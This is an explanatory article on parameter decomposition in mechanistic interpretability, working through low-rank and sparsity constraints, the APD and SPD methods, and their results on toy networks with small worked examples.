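# Low-rank and sparsity constraints in the decomposition of neural network weights

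## Why a network's weights have no single obvious set of parts

Weight decomposition, also known as parameter decomposition, is a family of methods that write a trained neural network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, as a sum of parts. Researchers hope that each part does one job that a person can understand. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms a network has learned. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a method and tried it on toy networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a method that needs less compute, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed a small language model with 67 million weights.

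A network's weights can be split into a sum of parts in infinitely many ways, and every such sum reproduces the target model (the network under study) exactly. Accuracy therefore cannot determine which set of parts is right. Every decomposition method needs an inductive bias, which is a built-in preference for some solutions over others that fit equally well. Existing methods favor low-rank parts and parts that are needed for few inputs.

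### Matrices, rank and outer products

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another in stages. The list at each stage is a vector of activations. A typical stage multiplies that vector by a weight matrix, a rectangular table of numbers, and then applies a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. In a language model, the input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for every possible next token. Attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another, also use weight matrices, divided among several attention heads.

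The simplest nonzero matrix is an outer product, written uvᵀ, where u and v are lists of numbers. Its entry in row i and column j is uᵢ times vⱼ. Given an input x, it computes the dot product v·x, which measures how far x points along v, and multiplies u by that number, so the output always lies along u. With u = (2, 1) and v = (1, 3), the input (1, 1) gives v·x = 4 and hence the output (8, 4). The input (3, −1) gives zero because it is at right angles to v.

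An outer product of two vectors is a matrix of rank one, which responds to one input direction and produces output along one direction. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it acts on, which is also the smallest number of outer products that add up to it. Rank one is a severe limit. A 3,072 by 768 matrix, a size that occurs in the 67-million-weight model, holds about 2.4 million numbers, while an outer product of the same shape is specified by 3,840.

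The standard way to write a matrix as a sum of outer products is the singular value decomposition (SVD). University of Illinois' *Singular Value Decompositions* writes a matrix A as σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where the singular values σ set the strength of each term. The u vectors are at right angles to one another, and so are the v vectors. The rank of A is the number of non-zero singular values.

### Why anyone would decompose weights

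A network is already divided into neurons, attention heads and layers. Braun and colleagues grant that a neuron-by-neuron description is fully accurate, but they object that it is needlessly long and that its units are mixed. One neuron often contributes to several unrelated computations, and a single computation may be spread over many neurons, several heads or even several layers.

The most popular alternative starts from activations. Sparse autoencoders look for directions in the activation vectors that are active on recognisable kinds of input, and transcoders are wide, sparsely active replacement layers trained to imitate a layer of the target model. Researchers have learned a good deal from these tools about what networks represent. But Goodfire, the company behind the 2026 work, points out in its short *Paper Summary* that activations are the inputs and outputs of a computation, and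 a record of them does not show how the weights get from one to the other. A transcoder has its own weights and a different mathematical form from the layer it imitates. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude in the 2026 paper that this makes it hard to know which weights of the target model to edit for a given effect, and hard to predict how the model will behave on data unlike the data under study. Working with parts of the weights avoids both problems in principle, since deleting or altering a part is already an edit to the target model. Experiments are needed to determine whether the parts that a method finds are good enough for this.

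Researchers have found interpretable structure by applying the SVD to weights, but the method fails where a network uses superposition. In superposition, a network represents or computes more things than it has dimensions or neurons, with small interference between them. For example, five features can be stored in two dimensions as arrows of length one pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Switching on one feature gives a reading of 1 along its own arrow, 0.31 along each neighbour and −0.81 along each of the two opposite arrows. If few features are on at once, a later ReLU with a suitable threshold can remove the false readings.

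The matrix that maps the five features into the plane has rank two, so its SVD has only two terms, too few to give each feature its own. Weight-decomposition methods therefore allow more parts than the rank of the matrix. Each feature can then have its own part, but the number of possible decompositions also increases greatly.

### One matrix, many splits

The 2-by-2 identity matrix I, which returns every input unchanged, can be split into parts in many ways. Let e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1) be the coordinate axes. Then I = e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ, where one part copies the first coordinate and the other copies the second. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives a = (1, 1)/√2 and b = (1, −1)/√2. The part aaᵀ has the rows (½, ½) and (½, ½), the part bbᵀ has the rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½), and these two also add up to I. Any other angle works too. Every part in these decompositions has rank one, so a low-rank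 constraint alone does not single out one decomposition.

Other matrices have the same ambiguity as the identity matrix. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) notes that if M = UVᵀ, then M = (UR)(VR)ᵀ for any rotation R, and the new columns can look nothing like the old ones. Stricter conditions can restore uniqueness, and *Introduction to Tensor Decompositions and their Applications in Machine Learning* (2017) gives the SVD's orthogonality requirement as an example. This requirement does not help with I, because its two singular values are equal and any pair of perpendicular axes gives a valid SVD. Even when the SVD is unique, it depends only on the matrix, not on which inputs arrive or what later layers do with the result.

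Suppose each input lies along e₁ or e₂. For the input (3, 0), in the first split, e₁e₁ᵀ returns (3, 0) and e₂e₂ᵀ returns zero, so deleting e₂e₂ᵀ doesn't change the output. In the turned split, aaᵀ returns (1.5, 1.5) and bbᵀ returns (1.5, −1.5), so both are needed to produce (3, 0). The first split needs one part per input and the turned split needs two, so a preference for sparse use, meaning few parts at a time, selects the first.

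The choice between the splits depends on the data. If the inputs had lain along a and b, the turned split would have been sparser. If they had pointed in all directions, both splits would have used both parts on nearly every input, so sparsity could not have decided between them. Bushnaq and colleagues encountered the last case in 2025, when they put an identity matrix in the middle of the pentagon network. Their method returned two rank-one parts that summed to the identity, and nearly every input required both. The meaningful unit there is the rank-two sum of the parts, not the particular pair.

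### Three things that "simple" can mean

Writers call a decomposition simple, or sparse, for three largely unrelated reasons. Low rank limits what each part can do. A rank-one part responds to only one input direction and writes in only one output direction, so a reader has just those two directions to interpret. Sparse use limits how many parts are active at once. The reader can follow one prediction through a handful of parts, and can guess at a part's job by collecting the inputs for which it is needed. Weight sparsity means that most individual weights are exactly zero. Each neuron then connects to few others, and the reader can hope to draw the wiring by hand.

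None of the three implies another. A matrix full of ones has rank one and not a single zero. A large identity matrix is almost all zeros and has the highest rank its size allows. Either could be in use on every input or on hardly any. The 2-by-2 example separates the three constraints as well, if one asks which split each would prefer:

| Constraint | Inputs along e₁ or e₂ | Inputs along a or b |
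|---|---|---|
| Low rank | no preference | no preference |
| Sparse use | first split | turned split |
| Weight sparsity | first split | first split |

Weight sparsity favours e₁e₁ᵀ, which has one non-zero entry, over aaᵀ, which has four, whatever the inputs are. This ties the decomposition to individual neurons, which suits a network where each neuron has a clear function. Braun and colleagues raise a related objection to earlier work that isolates a function by masking single weights. They argue that such masks favour parts aligned with neurons or single weights, which gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, does not necessarily favour.

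### What the methods ask of the parts

The 2025 papers list three requirements, called faithfulness, minimality and simplicity. The 2026 paper lists four, because it states as a separate requirement a condition that the earlier work included in its definition of an unused part. The methods use different losses to enforce these requirements.

The parts must add up to the weights of the target model. This condition ties them to that model, rather than to another network that might behave identically but work differently inside.

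The network must need only a few of the parts on any one input. A part counts as needed if removing it changes the output. Removing a part, or ablating it, means multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1, where 0 removes it completely. To use Goodfire's example, a model may store in its weights that Paris is the capital of France, and removing that knowledge should do no harm on a prompt about something else. This requirement rests on an assumption that Bushnaq and colleagues state openly in their 2026 paper, that a typical network does not use all its machinery on every input. If it did, there would be no separable parts to find. They also concede in a footnote that one must first accept that large networks have "mechanisms" at all.

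The unneeded parts must be removable in any combination, wholly or partly. The pentagon shows why. Call the five arrows f₁ to f₅. Their outer products, f₁f₁ᵀ to f₅f₅ᵀ, add up to 2.5 times the identity, so adding a sixth part, −1.5 times the identity, as filler gives the required sum, I. An input along f₁ seems to need only the first part, since f₁f₁ᵀ returns f₁ correctly when all the others are removed. By that test, this decomposition beats the genuine one, which needs two parts. But if the filler stays in place beside the first part, the output becomes −0.5 f₁, which points the wrong way, because the other four parts are no longer there to cancel the filler. At full scale, the same trick produces a lookup table, with one made-up part for each training example and a remainder that nothing seems to need. Bushnaq and colleagues use that case to argue for the stricter rule, under which every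 set of parts that includes the needed ones must give the original output.

Comparing an ablated model's output with the original output requires a measure, and two are common for language models. Cross-entropy compares a model with real text. It is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. KL divergence compares one model's probabilities p with another's q by summing p·log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, and it is zero only if the two agree exactly. If the target model gives two words 50% each and the ablated model gives them 25% and 75%, the KL divergence is about 0.14 in natural logarithms. An ablated model can match the target's cross-entropy and still make different mistakes, which KL divergence would detect.

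Finally, each part must be simple. Otherwise, one could call the whole network a single part, and the other three conditions would hold trivially. In these methods, "simple" mainly means low rank.

### Counting bits

The minimum description length principle connects the requirements. It holds that the best explanation of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to state, and Braun and colleagues apply it to the parts a network uses on each input. Suppose there are 1,024 parts, and stating how strongly one part acts takes 8 bits. Listing every strength then takes 8,192 bits per input. If use is sparse and only five parts matter, the description can name just those five, at 10 bits each, and give their strengths, for 90 bits in all.

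The same accounting shows when two rank-one parts should be merged. Kept separate, each takes 18 bits whenever an input needs it. Merged into one rank-two part, they share a name and take 26 bits whenever an input needs either or both. Merging therefore saves 10 bits when an input needs both and wastes 8 when it needs only one. The identity matrix inside the pentagon network should stay whole, since nearly every input needs both halves, while the identity matrix with inputs along e₁ or e₂ should be split into two rank-one parts. The number of bits allotted to a strength controls the size of the parts. At zero, merging adds no bits, and all the parts merge back into the target model's own weights. As the number rises, the parts get smaller, down to rank one.

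The count covers only the weights in use. It leaves out the nonlinear functions between the matrices, which do part of the computation, and the interactions between weights, which may be complicated even when few weights are in use. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore treat the rank limit as a proxy for computational simplicity. They say they have no reason to believe it is the best proxy, and they leave finding a general measure as an open problem.

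## A penalty that favours low rank: Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

In January 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It uses gradient descent to adjust a set of randomly initialised components so that they add up to the target model's weights, only a few are needed for any one input, and each has low rank. Each aim has its own loss, and the target model stays fixed.

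### Components the size of the network

A network's weights, laid end to end, form a list of N numbers, written θ*. An APD component is a list of the same length, with an entry for every weight in every layer. Braun and colleagues chose this format so that one component can do a whole job, even one that is spread across the network. An entry may be non-zero even where the target weight is zero, as in the turned split of the identity matrix, as long as other components cancel it.

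The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between θ* and the sum of the components. Training makes this loss small but not zero, so the components only approximately sum to θ*. APD does not decompose the biases, the constants that a layer adds after multiplying its input by the weights. They form one extra component that is always on.

### Choosing components for each input

A strict test of which components an input needs would try every combination of deletions, and 100 components have about 10³⁰ combinations. APD relies on an estimate instead. The network runs once on the input x, and a backward pass for each output gives the gradient, the rate at which that output changes as each weight changes. Multiplying each rate by the component's entry for that weight, and adding up over all weights, estimates how much the output would change if the component vanished. The attribution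 of component c combines these estimates over the d outputs:

A_c(x) = √[ (1/d) Σₒ ( Σᵢ (∂fₒ/∂θᵢ) · P_{c,i} )² ]

Here o runs over the outputs f, and i runs over the weights. The estimate is exact for the 2-by-2 identity matrix because the network is linear. On the input (3, 0), the part e₁e₁ᵀ has an attribution of 2.12 and e₂e₂ᵀ has zero. In the turned split, aaᵀ and bbᵀ each have an attribution of 1.5.

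APD then keeps the components with the highest attributions. The experimenter sets k, the average number of active components per input, and APD selects across a whole batch of inputs at once (batch top-k). With k = 1.28 and a batch of 2,048 inputs, APD keeps the 2,621 highest attributions in the batch, so one input may get three components and another none.

Finally, the network runs a second time with only the selected components as its weights, and the minimality loss measures how far the output is from the target model's. For the identity matrix with one component allowed, the first split gives no error on the input (3, 0). The turned split outputs (1.5, 1.5), and the resulting gradient pushes the selected component towards copying the first coordinate correctly. In an interview with Filan, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, co-author Lee Sharkey described how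 these updates accumulate. When two components share one job, one usually has a slightly higher attribution. Only that component receives the update, which raises its attribution on similar inputs in future.

The attributions also give some protection against the filler trick, in which −1.5 times the identity made the pentagon's parts add up correctly. On an input along f₁, the filler produces a longer output than f₁f₁ᵀ does, so it has the highest attribution and APD selects it first. On its own, its output points the wrong way, so the loss is large. But the second run only removes all the unselected components at once. It doesn't test partial removal or other combinations, though Braun and colleagues treat a low attribution as a sign that those would be harmless too.

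In some experiments they also trained the second run to reproduce some of the target model's intermediate activations, because it could otherwise produce the right output through a different computation. They have no principled rule for how many activations to match. Matching all of them exactly would be the wrong goal, because theories of superposition predict that unneeded components add noise before a ReLU and that the ReLU then removes it.

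### The singular-value penalty

The simplicity loss should reduce the total rank of the selected components, summed over all their weight matrices. Gradient descent cannot work on rank directly. A singular value of 0.001 adds as much to the rank as a singular value of 1,000, and shrinking it makes no difference to the rank until it reaches exactly zero. APD therefore minimises a smooth substitute:

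L_simplicity(x) = Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l Σ_m |λ_{c,l,m}|^p

The factor s_c(x) is 1 if component c is selected for x and 0 otherwise, and λ_{c,l,m} is the m-th singular value of the component's matrix in layer l. For one matrix, the sum over m is the p-th power of the Schatten p-norm. Braun and colleagues used p = 0.9 or p = 1.

The effect of p shows up in three matrices whose singular values all add up to 4:

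| Singular values | Rank | p = 2 | p = 1 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 16 | 4 | 3.48 | 2 |
| 3.9, 0.1, 0, 0 | 2 | 15.22 | 4 | 3.53 | 2.29 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With p = 2, the penalty is lower for many small singular values than for one large one. With p = 1, it is the same for all three matrices, and with p below 1, it is lowest for the rank-one matrix. This is because, for p below 1, the slope of λ^p gets steeper as λ approaches zero. At p = 0.5, a tiny reduction of a singular value of 0.01 reduces the penalty ten times as much as an equal reduction of a singular value of 1, so training tends to remove the small ones. At p = 0.9, it reduces the penalty only about 1.6 times as much. Even p = 1 favours low rank if the sum of squares of the singular values is fixed instead of their sum. For example, the penalty is then 2 for the singular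 values (2, 0, 0, 0) and 4 for (1, 1, 1, 1).

The penalty does not cap the rank. At p = 0.9, it is only 0.05 higher for the rank-two matrix in the table than for the rank-one matrix. If the rank-two matrix's weak extra direction lowers the other losses by more than that, after weighting, training will keep it. The weight on the penalty therefore matters a great deal. Braun and colleagues set it to 0.7 for one toy network and 20 for a larger one of the same kind.

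Running an SVD on every matrix of every component at every training step would be slow. APD instead stores each matrix as a sum of outer products of vectors U and V, and uses the length of U times the length of V in place of each singular value. Minimising the penalty then pushes these vectors towards the true singular vectors.

One flaw of the penalty is that it sums over layers, so it could be higher for a network that spreads a computation over two layers than for one that does essentially the same computation in a single layer. Braun and colleagues wanted a measure that depends on the algorithm and not on how the architecture divides it, but they had not found one.

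### The description-length argument and a gap in it

The minimum description length principle supplies a common reason for the minimality and simplicity losses. With C components in total and α bits to state one strength, the cost of describing what the network uses on an input x is:

bits(x) = log₂(C) × (number of components in use) + α × (total rank of the components in use)

Top-k selection stands in for the first term and the singular-value penalty for the second. The formula also implies that merging two rank-one components reduces the description length whenever the ratio of inputs that need both to inputs that need just one exceeds α/log₂(C). This threshold is 0.8 in the earlier example, which has 1,024 components and 8-bit strengths.

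The answer therefore depends on the data. Filan gave the example of a car whose steering wheel and speedometer are both in use whenever it moves, and asked whether APD would group them together. Sharkey replied that it depends on which function of the car one is trying to explain, and agreed that the inputs must include cases where one is used without the other.

The rank term is hard to justify. In the online discussion after the paper's release, a reader objected that a merged component has a single attribution, which takes α bits to state whatever the component's rank, so the second term should not grow with rank. One of the paper's authors replied that the idea is to state a strength for each rank-one piece separately. He noted that computing a component's attribution involves adding up the attributions of its pieces, but conceded that nothing in the method uses the separate numbers afterwards.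 Someone who received the description only to know which components to switch on would not need them. He called this part of the mathematics unsatisfying and was still looking for a reason to send the separate numbers.

The gap matters because, without the rank term, the shortest description would always be a single component containing the whole network. A preference for low rank may still be sensible, but then it is an extra assumption rather than a consequence of counting bits.

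The principle also doesn't determine the method's settings. Filan had expected it to determine how many components to use. Sharkey answered that the quantities involved are continuous, so one must first decide how much error and complexity to tolerate, then find the smallest number of active components that meets those limits. He hoped at best for a good set of trade-offs and doubted that a single optimum exists.

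### Toy networks with known answers

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks for which they believed they knew the right decomposition.

The pentagon network was the smallest. It computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W maps five input features into two dimensions and its transpose Wᵀ maps them back to five. Each feature is on 5% of the time. If only the third feature is on, only the third column of W matters, so the correct decomposition has one rank-one component per column. APD found all five. Their average cosine similarity to the true columns was 0.998 (1 means the same direction), but they had only 89% of the true length. In a version with 40 features in ten dimensions, the figures were 0.996 and 94%. The smaller network was harder to decompose, which Braun and colleagues attribute to the strong interference between features in a two-dimensional space. APD succeeded on it only after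 they computed the attributions from the components instead of the target model.

The next network had 50 neurons and 100 inputs, and had to return x + ReLU(x) for each input. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation, because the network seemed to compute more nonlinear functions than it had neurons. They expected one component per input, each involving many neurons, and trained 130 because some always died, meaning that no input activated them any more. For each of the 100 inputs, APD produced a component that used the same neurons as the target model did. The researchers then deleted half the components at random. The error rose sharply when they deleted the components for the active inputs. When those components remained, the output usually barely changed, and the exceptions came from components that also computed part of the function for a second input.

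The choice of k explains much of this mixing. Setting k = 1 matched the average number of inputs active at a time, but some batches had more active inputs than APD could select components for, so training rewarded components that did two complete jobs. Raising k to 1.28 removed that incentive but let APD select more components than it needed in most batches, so APD split some jobs across several components.

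Two later papers changed how this experiment is interpreted. APD had divided the matrix that carries the neurons' output back into the network into about 100 parts, roughly one per input. In their 2025 successor paper, Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that this was wrong and the matrix acts as a single rank-50 block on every input. They attributed the error to a poor choice of k, and acknowledged that they had at first been unsure which answer was correct. Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues, including APD co-author Stefan Heimersheim, then examined the network itself in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025). They found that its apparent success with 50 neurons depended on an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training task, and vanished when they removed the mixing. The network can still be used to test whether components match the weights, but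 APD's result on it is weak evidence that the method can separate functions that a network really computes in superposition.

To test APD on computations spread over layers, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 25 neurons in each of two layers on the same task. APD found components that spanned both layers, though more of them did two jobs than in the one-layer network. A hard limit on rank worked better than the penalty. In a variant that forced each component's matrix in each layer to have rank one, no component could do two complete jobs, and the splitting of jobs across components almost disappeared.

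They also built a two-layer network by hand so that they would know its correct decomposition. It uses ten neurons to approximate each of four trigonometric curves, and four switches in the input determine which curves it adds up. APD mostly assigned one curve to each component, but some weights ended up in the wrong component. Small changes to the settings made training diverge, and Braun and colleagues say they cherry-picked the run they show.

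These results show that the losses can lead to roughly the right answer. They are weaker evidence that APD would find an answer nobody knew, because the team chose k by searching for values that gave the known mechanisms, as Sharkey told Filan. Bushnaq and colleagues also report that APD failed to find the right components in the pentagon network with an identity matrix in the middle. Braun and colleagues had argued that APD should keep such a linear map whole, however many spare components it had, because adding components could not lower the losses any further.

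### Why APD needed a successor

Memory was the most obvious obstacle. Every component is as large as the target model, so decomposing a model of 67 million weights into 1,000 components would mean training 67 billion numbers. If the number of components grew in proportion to the model's size, memory use would grow with the square of that size. Most of that memory would be wasted if, as Braun and colleagues expected, the typical component has low rank and occupies only a few layers.

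The second obstacle was that the weights on the losses and, to a lesser extent, k could change the outcome, though learning rates and batch sizes made little difference. For a real language model, nobody knows in advance how many components an input needs. Bushnaq and colleagues think top-k selection also makes training unstable because only the selected components learn from an input. If APD wrongly leaves out a component, the second run does not correct it. They also say that APD struggled with networks of more than two layers.

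The shortened components in the pentagon network point to a fault in the penalty, which depends on the size of the singular values even though rank does not. At p = 0.9, shrinking a rank-one matrix's only singular value from 4 to 3.6 cuts the penalty by 9% and leaves the rank at one. Training therefore makes components smaller at some loss of accuracy. If the right components are too small to add up to the target weights, others must make up the difference, so the simplicity and faithfulness losses conflict. Top-k selection made the shrinkage worse in the compressed-computation network by spreading jobs over several components.

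APD's use of gradient attributions was the fault most likely to worsen as models got larger. A gradient describes the effect of a small change, but deleting a component is a large change. Sharkey gave the example of attention, which uses a function called the softmax to turn scores into shares that add up to 1. Suppose an attention head compares two positions in a text, and the first scores 10 points higher and so receives 99.995% of the attention. The gradient predicts that deleting the component responsible for the lead would reduce that share by about 0.05 percentage points. The share would actually fall by about 50 percentage points, because the two positions would then have equal scores. A component that strongly affects the output can therefore receive an attribution close to zero, and APD would then train the wrong components on that input. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the attributions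 with learned causal importances, which they train by deleting random amounts of the parts that seem unneeded and checking the output.

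## A hard rank-one limit: Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

In June 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced APD's penalty on rank with a fixed limit. Their method, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), splits every weight matrix into rank-one pieces from the start, so it needs no loss term for low rank. SPD also replaces top-k selection with learned causal importances, so the experimenter no longer has to guess how many pieces an input needs.

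### One read direction and one write direction

SPD approximates a weight matrix W by a sum of C outer products:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

Each term is a subcomponent, which reads along V and writes along U. For a vector of activations a, the subcomponent's inner activation is V·a. The experimenter chooses C, which may exceed the number of rows or columns of W to allow for superposition.

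The rank-one limit lets SPD use much less memory than APD. With 4,000 subcomponents, SPD stores about 15 million numbers for a 3,072 by 768 matrix, 6.5 times as many as the matrix itself contains. With 4,000 components, APD would have to store 4,000 copies of the whole target model.

The rank-one limit also prevents the shrinkage that APD's singular-value penalty caused. SPD still has a sparsity penalty, but it applies to the predictions of which subcomponents matter, not to the lengths of U and V, so shrinking a subcomponent doesn't reduce the penalty.

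However, SPD splits larger mechanisms into pieces. A rank-two mechanism becomes at least two subcomponents, and a mechanism that spans three layers becomes at least three. Researchers must then work out which subcomponents belong together. Bushnaq and colleagues did this by inspection in 2025, because they knew what to expect in their toy networks. They introduced an explicit clustering method in 2026.

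### Predicting what an input needs

The causal importance g of a subcomponent is the fraction of it, from 0 to 1, that must be kept to preserve the network's output on a given input. If g is 0, removing all or part of the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged. If g is 0.95, up to 5% of it can be removed, and if g is 1, all of it must stay.

Measuring g directly would require trying infinitely many combinations of partial removals, so SPD trains a small neural network for each subcomponent to predict g. In most of the 2025 experiments, this predictor had 16 hidden neurons and 49 trainable parameters. It receives only the inner activation V·a and clips its output to between 0 and 1.

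At every training step, SPD draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and computes a mask:

m = g + (1 − g)·r

The mask is thus uniformly distributed between g and 1. The network runs with each subcomponent multiplied by its mask, and the stochastic reconstruction loss compares its output with the target model's. This loss can be the mean squared error for toy networks and the KL divergence for language models. One random draw of the masks per step was enough.

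If a low mask damages the output, gradient descent can either raise g, so that the mask stays higher in future, or turn U and V so that removing the subcomponent does less harm. These changes to U and V are how the subcomponents find their directions. Even a subcomponent with g = 0 has an average mask of ½, so it still takes part in the computation and training can correct it, unlike a component that top-k selection leaves out.

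Masking every subcomponent in the network at once makes the loss noisy. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a second reconstruction loss that masks one matrix at a time and leaves the others whole. This loss still measures the error at the network's final output. The faithfulness loss is the same as in APD.

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition uses tiny predictors because they need little compute, but the method would also work with more elaborate ones. A predictor sets only the lowest value a mask may take, and the actual value is drawn at random from that minimum upward, so the predictor cannot encode an answer in the exact strength of a subcomponent. However, a predictor whose only input is a single inner activation may be too limited for real models, since what happens in later layers can determine whether a subcomponent matters.

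### The importance penalty and its exponent

The reconstruction losses alone would allow a useless solution in which every causal importance is 1. Nothing would ever be removed, and the output would always be right. The importance penalty therefore charges for every importance above zero:

L_importance = Σ g^p

The sum runs over all subcomponents of all matrices. The experimenter chooses the exponent p and the coefficient β, which sets the weight of the penalty relative to the other losses.

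The 2-by-2 identity matrix, split into e₁e₁ᵀ and e₂e₂ᵀ, shows how the losses interact. On the input (3, 0), e₁e₁ᵀ supplies the whole output. If its mask is m, the squared error is 9(1 − m)², which averages 3(1 − g)² when m is uniform between the importance g and 1. With p = 1, the total loss is 3(1 − g)² + βg, which is lowest at g = 1 − β/6, or 0.9995 for β = 0.003. The other part, e₂e₂ᵀ, returns zero, so its importance can fall to zero without adding any error. If the split is turned by 45 degrees, both parts contribute to the output, both importances stay close to 1, and the penalty is twice as high. Training therefore favours the first split. If the penalty is too strong, such as β = 3, the best value of g is only 0.5, and the masked network often gives the wrong output.

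Sparse autoencoders often use a similar penalty on feature strengths, with p at most 1. With a larger exponent, splitting a feature would lower the penalty. At p = 2, for example, replacing one feature of strength 1 with two identical features of strength ½ reduces the penalty from 1 to ½. Bushnaq and colleagues found that SPD also works with p above 1, and they believe this is because splitting a subcomponent does not divide its causal importance. If a needed subcomponent splits into two halves, removing either half still damages the output. Each half therefore has an importance of about 1, and the penalty rises from about 1 to about 2 for any p.

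Stochastic Parameter Decomposition used p = 1 for the pentagon network and p = 2 for the larger toy networks, and predicted that many other settings would work equally well there. The exponent still affects how heavily small importances are penalized. An importance of 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the penalty at p = 2, 0.01 at p = 1 and 0.63 at p = 0.1. A high exponent barely penalizes small importances, while a very low one comes close to counting how many subcomponents have any importance at all.

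### Why removal must work in any combination

A simpler method would remove all the unneeded parts completely and check the output once. A lookup table would pass this test perfectly without explaining how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues construct one in their 2026 paper. For every training input x, they invent a low-rank component θ_x that makes the network give the target model's output on x when all other components are absent. They assign it an importance of 1 on x and 0 on every other input. They then add a final component, equal to the target weights minus the sum of all the invented ones, with an importance of 0 on every input.

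The components sum exactly to the target weights, but one can construct them without examining the target model's internals, and they would not work on new inputs.

Random masks exclude the lookup table because they keep random amounts of the components that supposedly don't matter. The effect is easy to calculate for a network without nonlinear functions. Let z₁, z₂, … be the outputs of the unneeded components on the input x. The random masks take away a share of each, with an average of ½ and a variance of 1/12, so the expected squared error is:

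¼·|z₁ + z₂ + …|² + (1/12)·(|z₁|² + |z₂|² + …)

In the lookup table, θ_x alone gives the right output on x, so the outputs of all the other components must sum to zero, which makes the first term zero. The second term is zero only if each of those components outputs zero on x. Components made for other inputs generally do not, and the last component must cancel their combined output.

The pentagon's filler trick, in which f₁f₁ᵀ alone seems to be enough for an input along f₁, fails for the same reason. The other four outer products and the filler also respond to that input. The squared lengths of their outputs add up to 3.75, so the expected error is about 0.31. The decomposition into two rank-one parts has no error. Its only disadvantage is that it needs one more part per input, which adds 0.003 to the loss at the weight of 0.003 that Bushnaq and colleagues used for this network.

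The strict rule also determines which components count as important in less contrived cases. Suppose one component adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either alone changes the output, so both count as important. If two components instead do the same job, removing either alone leaves the output unchanged but removing both changes it, so at least one must count as important.

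Bushnaq and colleagues also favor the rule because it allows explanations of single inputs to be combined. If one set of components explains the output on x₁ and another explains the output on x₂, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. In the lookup table, θ₁ and θ₂ together would usually give the wrong output on either input. Without the strict rule, we would have no reason to expect explanations of single inputs to add up to an explanation of the whole network.

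Random masks enforce the rule only on average. With thousands of unneeded subcomponents, most random effects cancel. Random draws would almost never keep every subcomponent that pushes the output one way and remove every one that pushes it the other way, though such a combination might be damaging. The 2026 method therefore adds adversarial masks, which an optimiser tunes to do as much damage as possible.

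### Results on toy networks

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on the networks from the APD paper and on three new ones. Two of these were the superposition networks with an identity matrix added in the middle, and the third was a three-layer version of the compressed-computation network.

| Target network | Expected decomposition | SPD's result |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon: 5 features in 2 dimensions | 5 columns | 5 columns, at 99% of their true length |
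| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 40 columns | 40 columns, at 101% |
| Pentagon with identity matrix | 5 columns and one rank-2 block | as expected, columns at 99% |
| 40 features with identity matrix | 40 columns and one rank-10 block | as expected, columns at 103% |
| 50 neurons in one layer, 100 inputs | 100 input parts; output matrix uncertain | 100 input parts and one rank-50 output block |
| 25 neurons in each of two layers, 100 inputs | 100 input parts and one output block, all spanning both layers | as expected, with a rank-50 block |
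| 17 neurons in each of three layers, 102 inputs | 102 input parts and one output block, all spanning the three layers | as expected, with a rank-51 block |

In all four superposition networks, the average cosine similarity between the subcomponents and the true columns rounded to 1.000. The recovered columns also kept almost their full length, unlike those recovered by APD.

SPD also left spare subcomponents unused. For the pentagon, it had 20 available per matrix but used five for the columns and, in the version with an identity matrix, two for the identity. The rest shrank to almost nothing. A transcoder given more features can keep dividing the same linear map into finer pieces, each active on fewer inputs. SPD cannot gain by doing this, because its pieces must add up to the original matrix.

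In the one-layer compressed-computation network, Bushnaq and colleagues switched on one input at a time and looked at the causal importances. Each input activated one subcomponent of the matrix that feeds the neurons, and that subcomponent used the same neurons as the target model did. SPD had exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix, the same as the number of inputs, so the experiment did not test whether SPD would leave spare subcomponents of that matrix unused. The two-layer and three-layer runs tested this with 400 and 500 subcomponents per matrix.

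The deeper networks gave less tidy results. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' contributions through individual neurons were slightly too large, for reasons the researchers did not understand. Results for both deeper networks also varied with the random starting point of training. The researchers inferred the groupings across layers in the table from which subcomponents were important on the same inputs, because the method does not output these groupings directly.

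The weight chosen for the importance penalty could still change the decomposition. If it was too low, a single input activated many subcomponents of the input matrix, and if it was too high, SPD broke the rank-50 output block into about 100 subcomponents, roughly one per input. The latter result resembles the APD decomposition that Bushnaq and colleagues rejected. They had some independent grounds for calling the SPD result spurious, because the importances of the main subcomponents fell far below 1 and the reconstruction losses were high.

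In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues traced most of this splitting to a detail of the implementation. A predictor whose output is clipped at zero receives no gradient below zero, so it can get stuck there. To avoid this, SPD had let the output fall slightly below zero, with a slope of 0.01, but this made some masks negative, which reversed the effect of their subcomponents and made training unstable. The newer version clips negative masks to zero and uses a straight-through estimator, which passes back a small artificial gradient only when that gradient would raise the value. This largely removes the spurious splitting. The 100-part split was therefore mostly an artefact, although a penalty that is too strong can still push importances too low, as the identity example shows.

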